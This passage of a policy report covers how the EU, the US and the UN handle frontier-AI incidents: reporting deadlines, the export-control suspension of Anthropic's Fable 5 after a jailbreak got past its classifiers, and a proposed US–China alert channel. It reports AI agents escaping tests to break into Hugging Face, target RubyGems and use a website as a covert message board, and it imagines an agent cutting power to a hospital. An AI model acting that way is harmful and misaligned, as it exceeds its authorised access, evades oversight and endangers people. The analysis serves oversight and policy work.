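The Act sets no deadline in days for reporting incidents involving general-purpose models. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful ones to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code of Practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply, sets deadlines in days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it, but Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*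 (Soares, 2026). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the Code's shortest deadlines with those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| Rule | Type of event | First report due | Clock starts when | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The company learns that its model was involved | In use, for companies that signed |
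| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's parameters | 5 days | Same | Same |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days | Same | Same |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Same | Same |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | The company learns of the incident | High-risk duties postponed |
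| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, otherwise 15 days | The developer discovers the incident or the risk | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires serious incidents involving AI systems in sensitive uses, such as recruitment or running infrastructure, to be reported to national authorities. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* gave its starting date as August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Until then, Article 73 has almost nothing to apply to.

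### A three-day emergency

Suppose that at noon on a Monday, an agent built on a model already on sale in Europe breaks into a regional electricity company and cuts the power to several towns and a hospital. The company's engineers remove the agent at noon on Thursday. Suppose also that the New York law is already in force and that the developer reports at the last permitted moment. Each day in the table below counts as 24 hours.

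| Day | If the developer notices at once | If the developer notices on Wednesday at noon |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | No report is due | The developer knows nothing |
| Tuesday | Report to a Californian or other public authority due at noon, because lives are at risk | The developer knows nothing |
| Wednesday | Report to the AI Office due at noon, if the disruption counts as serious and irreversible | The developer discovers its model's role |
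| Thursday | Report to New York due at noon, as the emergency ends | Report under California's 24-hour rule due at noon |
| Afterwards | Report to the AI Office due on Saturday, if the event counts only as a cybersecurity breach | Reports due to the AI Office on Friday or the following Monday, and to New York on Saturday |

Even a developer that noticed the incident at once could follow the rules and not report it to the AI Office until Wednesday. On Tuesday, an American authority might know that an AI model was involved, while a European cybersecurity authority might know about the break-in, because the EU's NIS2 directive requires operators of essential services to send an early warning within 24 hours. But the electricity company might not know that the intruder was an AI agent, and its warning would go to its national authority rather than the AI Office.

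The word "irreversible" makes it harder to tell which deadline applies. On Monday and Tuesday, when the developer has to choose, nobody knows how long the power will be off. The power comes back on Thursday, so the developer could reasonably argue that the disruption was never irreversible and that the five-day deadline applied. The AI Office would then hear about the disruption on Saturday, two days after the emergency ended.

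A report on Wednesday would also contain little detail. The AI Office might learn which model was involved and roughly what it had done, but not how many copies were running. The Code then requires an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The AI Office could immediately ask for more information, and the procedural regulation lets it arrange a live feed of data from the company, but setting that up for the first time during a blackout would be difficult.

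Weekends can extend the legal deadlines further. Under the procedural regulation, time limits in the Act start on the working day after the event that triggers them, so a limit triggered on a Friday night would normally start on Monday. The regulation does not mention the Code's deadlines.

### When the company has not noticed

All the deadlines in the first table depend on what the company knows. OpenAI did not recognise its agents' attack on Hugging Face until 20 July. Under the Code's five-day rule, it could have waited until 25 July, twelve days after Hugging Face removed the agents. OpenAI reported much sooner than that, but the Commission still learned of the attack about a week after it had ended, so a shorter deadline would have made no difference.

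The rules also give a company with poor monitoring more time, because it discovers its incidents later. The Act limits this problem by requiring companies to keep track of serious incidents. But the Code's deadlines apply to serious incidents, not to warnings of them, and OpenAI's staff had investigated an alert about the same test on 27 June. An employee worried by such an alert could now use the Commission's confidential whistleblower tool, described in AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The tool is for reporting illegal conduct, so the employee would have to suspect that the company was breaking the law.

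A company can also know about an event and decide that it is not serious. In May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software, and independent security researchers made this public in September. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had sent the AI Office no formal report. OpenAI said that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. OpenAI also did not report a case in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious" narrowly. The Act allows room for this because it leaves many of the terms in its definition undefined or vague (DLA Piper, 2025).

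### The case for prevention

The Commission's defenders reply that the Act's main purpose is to prevent emergencies. It requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of powerful models, and Regnier calls the rules "fully fit for purpose". When Commission officials discussed the intrusions in July, they stressed the monitoring that developers themselves must do. This division of work is reasonable because a developer can stop an agent in its own test environment faster than any official in Brussels can. Zhang and colleagues make a similar case for safety policies that companies adopt in advance, comparing them to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

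The summer's intrusions are not a fair test of this argument, because the companies' duties already applied in July but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for neglecting them. If the threat of fines now leads developers to isolate their tests properly, the AI Office may never need its urgent powers.

But the Commission has promised more than prevention. Hunton lists "swift intervention" among the Commission's stated aims for incident reporting under Article 73, and a report that can arrive after the emergency does not serve that aim. The power to issue interim measures would also be unnecessary if prevention always worked.

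The Commission would need political courage to use that power quickly. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google in July under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Benifei wants the Commission to guarantee the AI Office political backing, operational independence and more technical staff. Without that backing, the AI Office could have the evidence for an urgent order against an American developer and still have to wait for a political decision.

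## The United States in 2026: temporary restrictions on frontier models and the limits of emergency powers

In the United States, the political decision took about a day. On the evening of Thursday 11 June 2026, Amazon warned the White House about Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had released two days earlier. By about 10 p.m. on Friday, users everywhere had lost access. No European official has yet tried to take a commercial model off the market that quickly. But the Trump administration used an export law, gave no detailed reasons, and lifted the restrictions before any court had ruled on them.

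### Who switched off Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of one model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. For this reason, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, had stronger safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests). Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round such safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that Thursday and Friday.

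The two sides describe the next hours differently. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had called at 1 p.m., given the company 90 minutes to take both models down and refused to explain the threat. Officials quoted in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) said Amodei had asked for more time and information. These accounts are partly compatible, since officials who wanted the model down that afternoon could easily have taken a request for more time as a refusal.

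In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

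Lutnick's order applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that he let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. On 30 June, after 18 days, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

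In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The government approved these customers one by one, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). OpenAI said it did not want this process to become the long-term default. It was free to refuse the request, but it had just seen Anthropic receive an order. One person familiar with that order told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime".

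### The evidence and who reviewed it

The administration's main known evidence was Amazon's report. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. A White House official said that the National Security Agency had looked at the findings, and officials felt they had "proof".

Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and Moussouris had received the report from Anthropic. But the government has apparently not published a technical assessment to compare with theirs.

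The administration may also have had another reason for the restrictions. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one unnamed source who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said that officials had not mentioned this in their talks about the jailbreak. If this suspicion was an important reason, the argument over the jailbreak left much of the administration's concern unaddressed, and better safeguards on Fable 5 would not have resolved it.

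No other department formally reviewed the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the law did not require one to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the department's AI centre, then still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By Anthropic's account, the centre's researchers tested both the safeguards that Fable 5 had at launch and the improved ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts disagreed with the officials who had considered the safeguards too weak.

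The order led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

### Three laws written for other purposes

Lutnick cited two provisions of export-control law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the government to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Commerce Department's regulations allow it to write to a single company and require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The department can send one quickly because it doesn't have to give public notice or get the agreement of other departments.

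The legal difficulty is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model's parameters or code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites Commerce Department advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which concluded that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

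The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers, so access gradually gives away the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreign national a finished program as a release of technology. It considers the order's legal basis novel and uncertain. The second provision was also an odd choice, because it concerns particular countries and Lutnick used it to restrict foreign nationals from every country, including allies.

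A president has two other obvious laws to turn to, and neither fits much better.

| Law | Original purpose | How a president might use it on a model | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Keeping sensitive technology from foreign adversaries | Requiring a licence for foreign users | Online access may not be an export, and American users are outside its reach |
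| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Blocking transactions and property when a serious threat comes largely from abroad | Declaring an emergency and banning the supply of a model to foreigners | It needs a foreign threat and a foreign interest, and it protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Getting industry to produce what national defence needs | Demanding information, or giving government work priority on a company's computers | It helps the government obtain goods and services and gives it no clear power to halt a model |

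The Treasury already uses the 1977 law to stop companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia, so a ban on foreign access to a model would have some precedent. The Defense Production Act might be more useful for getting information. In 2023, President Biden used it to require developers to report how they trained and tested their most powerful models, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

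None of these laws clearly lets the government stop an American company from running its own tests in the United States. Less than two weeks after the export controls ended, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose first customers the government had approved. Officials had been worrying about who could use the model, but the intrusion came from OpenAI's own testing. After the attack, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

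### Voluntary rules and the threat behind them

Ten days before the Anthropic letter, Trump had promised developers a voluntary system. The executive order he signed on 2 June was a weaker version of a draft he had rejected on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. Sacks had reportedly raised concerns about the draft (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The order set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities and required agencies to design, by 1 August, a framework that would let developers show the government new models up to 30 days before release. It also disclaimed any authority to require licences or advance approval for models (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, 2026).

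Lutnick then imposed a licence requirement on one developer under a different law. Asked at the July hearing how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's voluntary route. By then Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to new models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued older cooperation, so it is hard to tell how much the threat contributed.

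On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Force plans to consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). At its first meeting, in mid-October, it adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Clayton said it had also agreed on how to put the accord into practice, according to RedState's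 *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The Force has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play, so its advice is due around February 2027.

The Justice Department added its own task force on 5 November. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will try to keep foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters from compromising or misusing American AI, and will work with Clayton's group. These bodies could improve policy and prosecutions, but none of their announced tasks is to respond to an emergency within hours, and the administration's only proven tool for doing that is still a letter like Lutnick's.

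### Should the executive decide alone?

The best-known defence of concentrated emergency power comes from two American law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that delay is especially harmful in an emergency and that only the executive can act quickly, keep secrets and draw on intelligence. Judges and legislators know less, so they cannot reliably tell good measures from bad ones. If they intervene, they will block some useful measures and slow down the rest. Posner and Vermeule conclude that judges and legislators should largely defer to the executive until the emergency is over. They also doubt that emergency powers always accumulate, because governments have often given them up after wars. *The Executive Unbound* (2010) adds that elections and public opinion restrain modern presidents more than law does.

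Critics reply that a few people who act quickly on secret evidence will make mistakes that nobody else can catch. Officials can also use emergency powers to punish opponents or help friends, and may keep those powers long after the danger has passed. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force 46 years later.

The Fable case supports Posner and Vermeule's point about speed, since neither a court hearing nor a vote in Congress would have produced a decision that Friday. Posner and Vermeule could argue that a wrongful suspension of 18 days does much less harm than a successful attack on a power grid, so officials should act even on weak evidence. The government reversed itself within three weeks, while lawmakers, customers and allied governments were complaining. It is unclear how much those complaints mattered, since Lutnick gave progress in his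 talks with Anthropic as the reason for allowing Mythos 5 back.

The case gives less support to their assumption that the executive knows more than anyone else. Officials learned of the jailbreak from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a cloud company with its own interests. The people who knew most about the safeguards worked at Anthropic. The National Security Agency may have added some information, but a judge who heard both companies might have been about as well informed as the officials who made the decision.

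The evidence of favouritism is mixed. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after contract talks broke down (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic was suing it. Sacks denied that this dispute had played any part. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit a model two weeks later, which it would hardly have done if it had only wanted to hurt Anthropic. An official told Axios that no other company's model had yet reached the level of Mythos. But because the government had published no standard for when a model is too dangerous, outsiders could not check whether it was treating the two companies alike.

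*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States now has a working kill switch for advanced AI but no settled rules for using it. Rozenshtein points out that a few days earlier Amodei himself had called for the government to have such a power, with protections against arbitrary use.

The government still has the power it used to impose the controls on Anthropic, even though those controls have ended. When Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back on 26 June, he reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Any future commerce secretary could send a similar letter to another company.

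### Checks that need not slow the first day

A government can act first and justify itself afterwards, so checks on emergency powers need not slow it down. The simplest check is an expiry date. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman proposed that a state of emergency should lapse after a few months unless the legislature renews it, first by 60% of votes, then 70%, then 80%. American law is much weaker, because under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 an emergency lapses after a year but the president alone can renew it. The export-control letter had no expiry date. With a seven-day limit, Lutnick would have had to give Anthropic a fresh justification by 19 June or let the order lapse.

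Published reasons would make errors and favouritism easier to detect. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick for the evidence, the criteria for lifting the controls, and whether rival models had the same abilities. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asked whether the department had followed the notice and review process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. The members were open to a classified meeting if necessary. Publishing the reasons in full could teach attackers how to use a jailbreak, but a government can publish the standard it applies while keeping the details secret.

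Anthropic is drafting a possible standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A high score could trigger government action. But these companies would write the test for their own products, and Anthropic already considers the Amazon jailbreak minor. A government would need its own experts to set the threshold and check the scores.

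Reporting to Congress worked poorly in June. Kessler answered questions at a budget hearing more than two weeks after the controls ended. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies. A legal duty to brief Congress within a few days would have let members question the evidence while the controls were in force.

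A lawsuit came closer to testing the order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge therefore decided whether using a model is an export. American courts can sometimes rule on an expired order if the government is likely to repeat it, but someone has to keep paying for the lawsuit. Congress also exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court, so a company can argue little except that the department lacked the power or violated the Constitution.

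## The United Nations and the US–China channel during the 2026 incidents

The June order against Anthropic cut off users in every country, and for several days in July nobody could say which country's model had attacked Hugging Face. Both problems were international, but the first prominent international response did not come until 23 September, when the United Nations Security Council held a briefing on AI. Two days later the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel to notify each other of AI incidents.

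| Date in 2026 | Days since Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 69 | Security Council briefing |
| By 24 September | 70 at most | First US–China talks on AI, during a round of trade negotiations |
| 25 September | 71 | White House announces the incident channel and further talks by November |
| 10 November | 117 | US Treasury secretary says the two sides have agreed to establish the channel |
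| 19 November | 126 | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen |
| 27 November | 134 | Reported date of the second US–China talks on AI |

Counting from 21 July, when OpenAI accepted responsibility, would take only five days off each figure.

### The Security Council briefing

France convened the meeting during the General Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* lists four outside speakers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reports that Delangue described the July attack and told members that his company had turned to a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than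 American ones. The Council heard from both the victim and the company responsible, but not until ten weeks after the attack.

Amodei asked governments for common testing standards and an international system for reporting serious incidents. Member states disagreed about how far to go. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Barrot called for an international regulatory framework and that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted emergency response mechanisms. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator and wanted each government to develop its own expertise, with international cooperation limited to sharing good practice.

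Diplomats also differed on whether AI is the Council's business. Before the meeting, *AI leaders to brief UN* in The Straits Times reported that an unnamed European diplomat had told Reuters that AI systems that escape control and endanger states fall "squarely within" the Council's mandate. A former OECD official wrote in IPS Journal that many members at the session warned against intruding on the work of other UN agencies. These positions are compatible if the Council deals with threats of war and leaves jobs and discrimination to other agencies. But when an agent breaks out of a test and into a company's servers, it is hard to decide who should handle it, because in the first hours nobody knows whether it is a foreign attack.

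The Council apparently decided nothing at the session, since press accounts describe speeches but mention no vote or resolution. It had already met to discuss AI in 2023 and 2024.

The Council can meet within hours because its members keep representatives at UN headquarters at all times, so the 69 days do not show how fast it can act. No government appears to have asked for an urgent meeting in July, which was probably reasonable, since the attack did little damage and OpenAI admitted its role within days. The September date suited the ministers who were already in New York.

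### The scientific panel, the Global Dialogue and the institutes

In the resolution that created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, the General Assembly asked the panel for a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Neither body has a mandate to investigate an incident or coordinate a response. If an agent had escaped in August 2026, the Dialogue would not have been due to meet again until 2027.

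Individual experts can speak sooner than the panel. Bengio told the Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", and he could have said so in July. But the panel would have had little to assess then, because OpenAI's technical report and the independent review did not come out until 26 August.

The network of AI institutes apparently took no joint public action on either intrusion. It has more of the right skills than the UN bodies, since its members employ people who test agents and can read their logs. But its members set it up to compare testing methods, and the name they gave it in December 2025 refers to measurement, evaluation and science. China is not a member, and most members would have needed OpenAI's permission to see anything.

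### What Washington and Beijing said they had agreed

Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) summarises two commitments in the White House fact sheet of 25 September. The governments would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and hold a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. The New York Times noted in its report for The Indian Express that he and Xi had not agreed on any safety protocols.

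Chinese accounts gave more attention to the dialogue than to the channel. The commerce ministry said on 24 September that the countries had held their first talks on AI within their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Four days later, a foreign ministry spokesman offered to continue the talks and stressed the UN's central role. Xinhua's report of his remarks, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), does not mention a channel. China's official account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more coordination against safety risks. But Beijing does not seem to dispute the agreement. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in China on 24 November, describes both the channel and the dialogue as agreed.

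The two governments also use different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but Chinese statements kept the term "artificial intelligence". The difference matters little in a speech, but it will matter to whoever drafts the channel's rules, because they will have to specify which systems the rules cover.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for the United States, said on 10 November that both governments had agreed to create a direct line to warn each other of serious incidents, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, paraphrases him as saying in the same speech that they were still establishing it. Neither report says that the line was working.

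It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th, but by early December apparently neither government had published an account of it. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen might count as the exchange, but five days after that meeting Caixin still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November.

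Bessent reported one understanding from the Shenzhen talks, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Officers on either side would therefore have only Bessent's wording to go by.

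### Who would answer, and what they would report

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps from existing AI safety institutions. The obvious American candidate is the centre at NIST, which had no permanent head in November.

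The governments also have not published a threshold for reporting. Before the summit, officials discussed covering AI incidents that reach a national security level. The experts VOA interviewed differed on what should trigger a report. Triolo suggested an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, a test that the Hugging Face intrusion would have met. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. OpenAI's agents did nothing comparable, so the United States would not have had to report their actions under Chan's threshold.

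Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has a reason to report an accident, because the other side might otherwise mistake it for an attack. It has no reason to announce an attack, and a victim who received a call describing an incident as an accident would have to judge whether that was true.

Even an honest official can report only what the company has disclosed. Triolo thinks both countries first need domestic rules that make major developers report serious incidents. If Beijing had called Washington on 14 July to ask about strange traffic from American servers, an American official could have asked OpenAI, but OpenAI did not yet know that its agents had attacked anyone. A call would have been more useful between 20 and 21 July, after the companies had matched the stolen credentials and before OpenAI went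 public. If the agents had come from a Chinese laboratory, an early admission from Beijing might have prevented the international crisis that Schneier feared.

### Earlier hotlines

The best-known crisis line grew out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to transmit and translate. The two governments signed an agreement on 20 June 1963 and opened the line on 30 August, 71 days later. It used teleprinters to give each side an exact text and time to think about it. An annex specified the cable route, the equipment and the languages. Operators sent regular test messages.

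The Washington–Moscow hotline proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the area. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

By early December 2026, the time since the White House announced the AI channel was about equal to the time the hotline had taken to open, but neither government had publicly named an operator or a starting date. The delay is partly understandable, because the hotline connected two leaders who already controlled the weapons in question, whereas the AI channel needs information from private companies.

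Military communication lines between the US and China have often failed for political reasons. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, American officials tried for hours to reach Chinese counterparts, who did not answer. The two defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008. But China cancelled several military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A common explanation is that Beijing treats military contact as dependent on good relations, while Washington wants it most when relations are bad.

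Contacts had improved by late 2026. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communication in Washington in early November, and that another group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters. A separate memorandum on preventing accidents was making slow progress because American officials disagreed about it. The talks show that both militaries currently want working communication lines, although nobody has tested them in a new confrontation.

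### The limits on international action

The veto is the clearest legal obstacle to a binding Security Council order. The Council can decide to meet with nine of its fifteen votes, and no permanent member can veto that decision. A binding order also needs nine votes, but any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto it. Most frontier developers are based in these two countries, so either could block an order against one of its own companies. The Council's September session did not test this, because members apparently had no resolution to vote on, but Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

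No country has a veto in the General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority, but these resolutions generally do not bind states. The Assembly therefore needs the agreement of the countries whose companies it wants to influence. Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed common safety rules and an international agency, but they cannot make the US government open an American laboratory to inspectors. IPS Journal contrasts this with the OECD's anti-bribery work, where members approve assessments of a country by consensus minus one, so the country under review cannot block its own assessment alone.

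International bodies also have no right to company information. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare intrusion on 10 September, Altman briefed the Security Council on the 23rd, and Prime Minister Albanese made the intrusion public on the 24th. Australia was not a member of the Council, and nothing required OpenAI to tell the members about the intrusion, even though it was a recent case of the kind they had met to discuss.

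Rivalry affects the US–China channel more directly than the UN. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and to foreign data centres that rent them out, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Bessent was therefore building the channel with Chinese officials while his department, the Treasury, was restricting Chinese AI.

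Holding the AI talks within the trade negotiations helps because the negotiators already know each other and meet often, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

An alert could also reveal how a model escaped, which would help anyone trying to attack its developer. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when tensions rise, but that whether it survives depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the relationship currently allows.

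### Bodies built for science and dialogue

Defenders of the UN can fairly say that its AI bodies were never meant to handle emergencies. In *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, a Mail & Guardian opinion article, the development writer Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah notes that a UN advisory group proposed seven measures in 2024, including the scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a fund to help poorer countries. He sees these as ways to build trust and share knowledge, and as an alternative to a "cumbersome world regulator". A common scientific assessment helps the many countries that have no frontier developer and few experts, because they could not easily produce one themselves.

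This defence works well for the panel and the Dialogue. Nobody expects the UN's climate panel to respond to a flood, and scientists who had to comment on every incident within a day would make more mistakes. The network of institutes can make a similar case, but its members' technical skills would be useful in an emergency if governments gave them access and a duty to help.

The Security Council is harder to defend on these grounds, because the UN Charter gives it responsibility for peace so that the UN can take "prompt and effective action". In an AI emergency, the Council can act that way only if its permanent members allow it and someone supplies the facts. The US–China channel was explicitly meant for incidents, so it is fair to judge it by whether someone answers when one occurs.

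The former OECD official argues in IPS Journal that governments can create institutions quickly when they want to, citing the International Energy Agency. Governments founded the agency in November 1974, about 13 months after the Arab oil embargo began. That was fast for a new international organisation, but the embargo had ended eight months earlier.

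## Table-top exercises: what officials did when an AI crisis was simulated

Officials have dealt with a prolonged AI emergency only in table-top exercises, where they discuss a simulated crisis and make decisions as they would in a real one. None of the incidents of 2026 forced a cabinet to manage such an emergency for days. Players in the exercises often had no plan to follow and no way to check what a developer told them. But most of the exercises lasted only a few hours, and several of their designers already thought that governments were unprepared.

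### The European exercises

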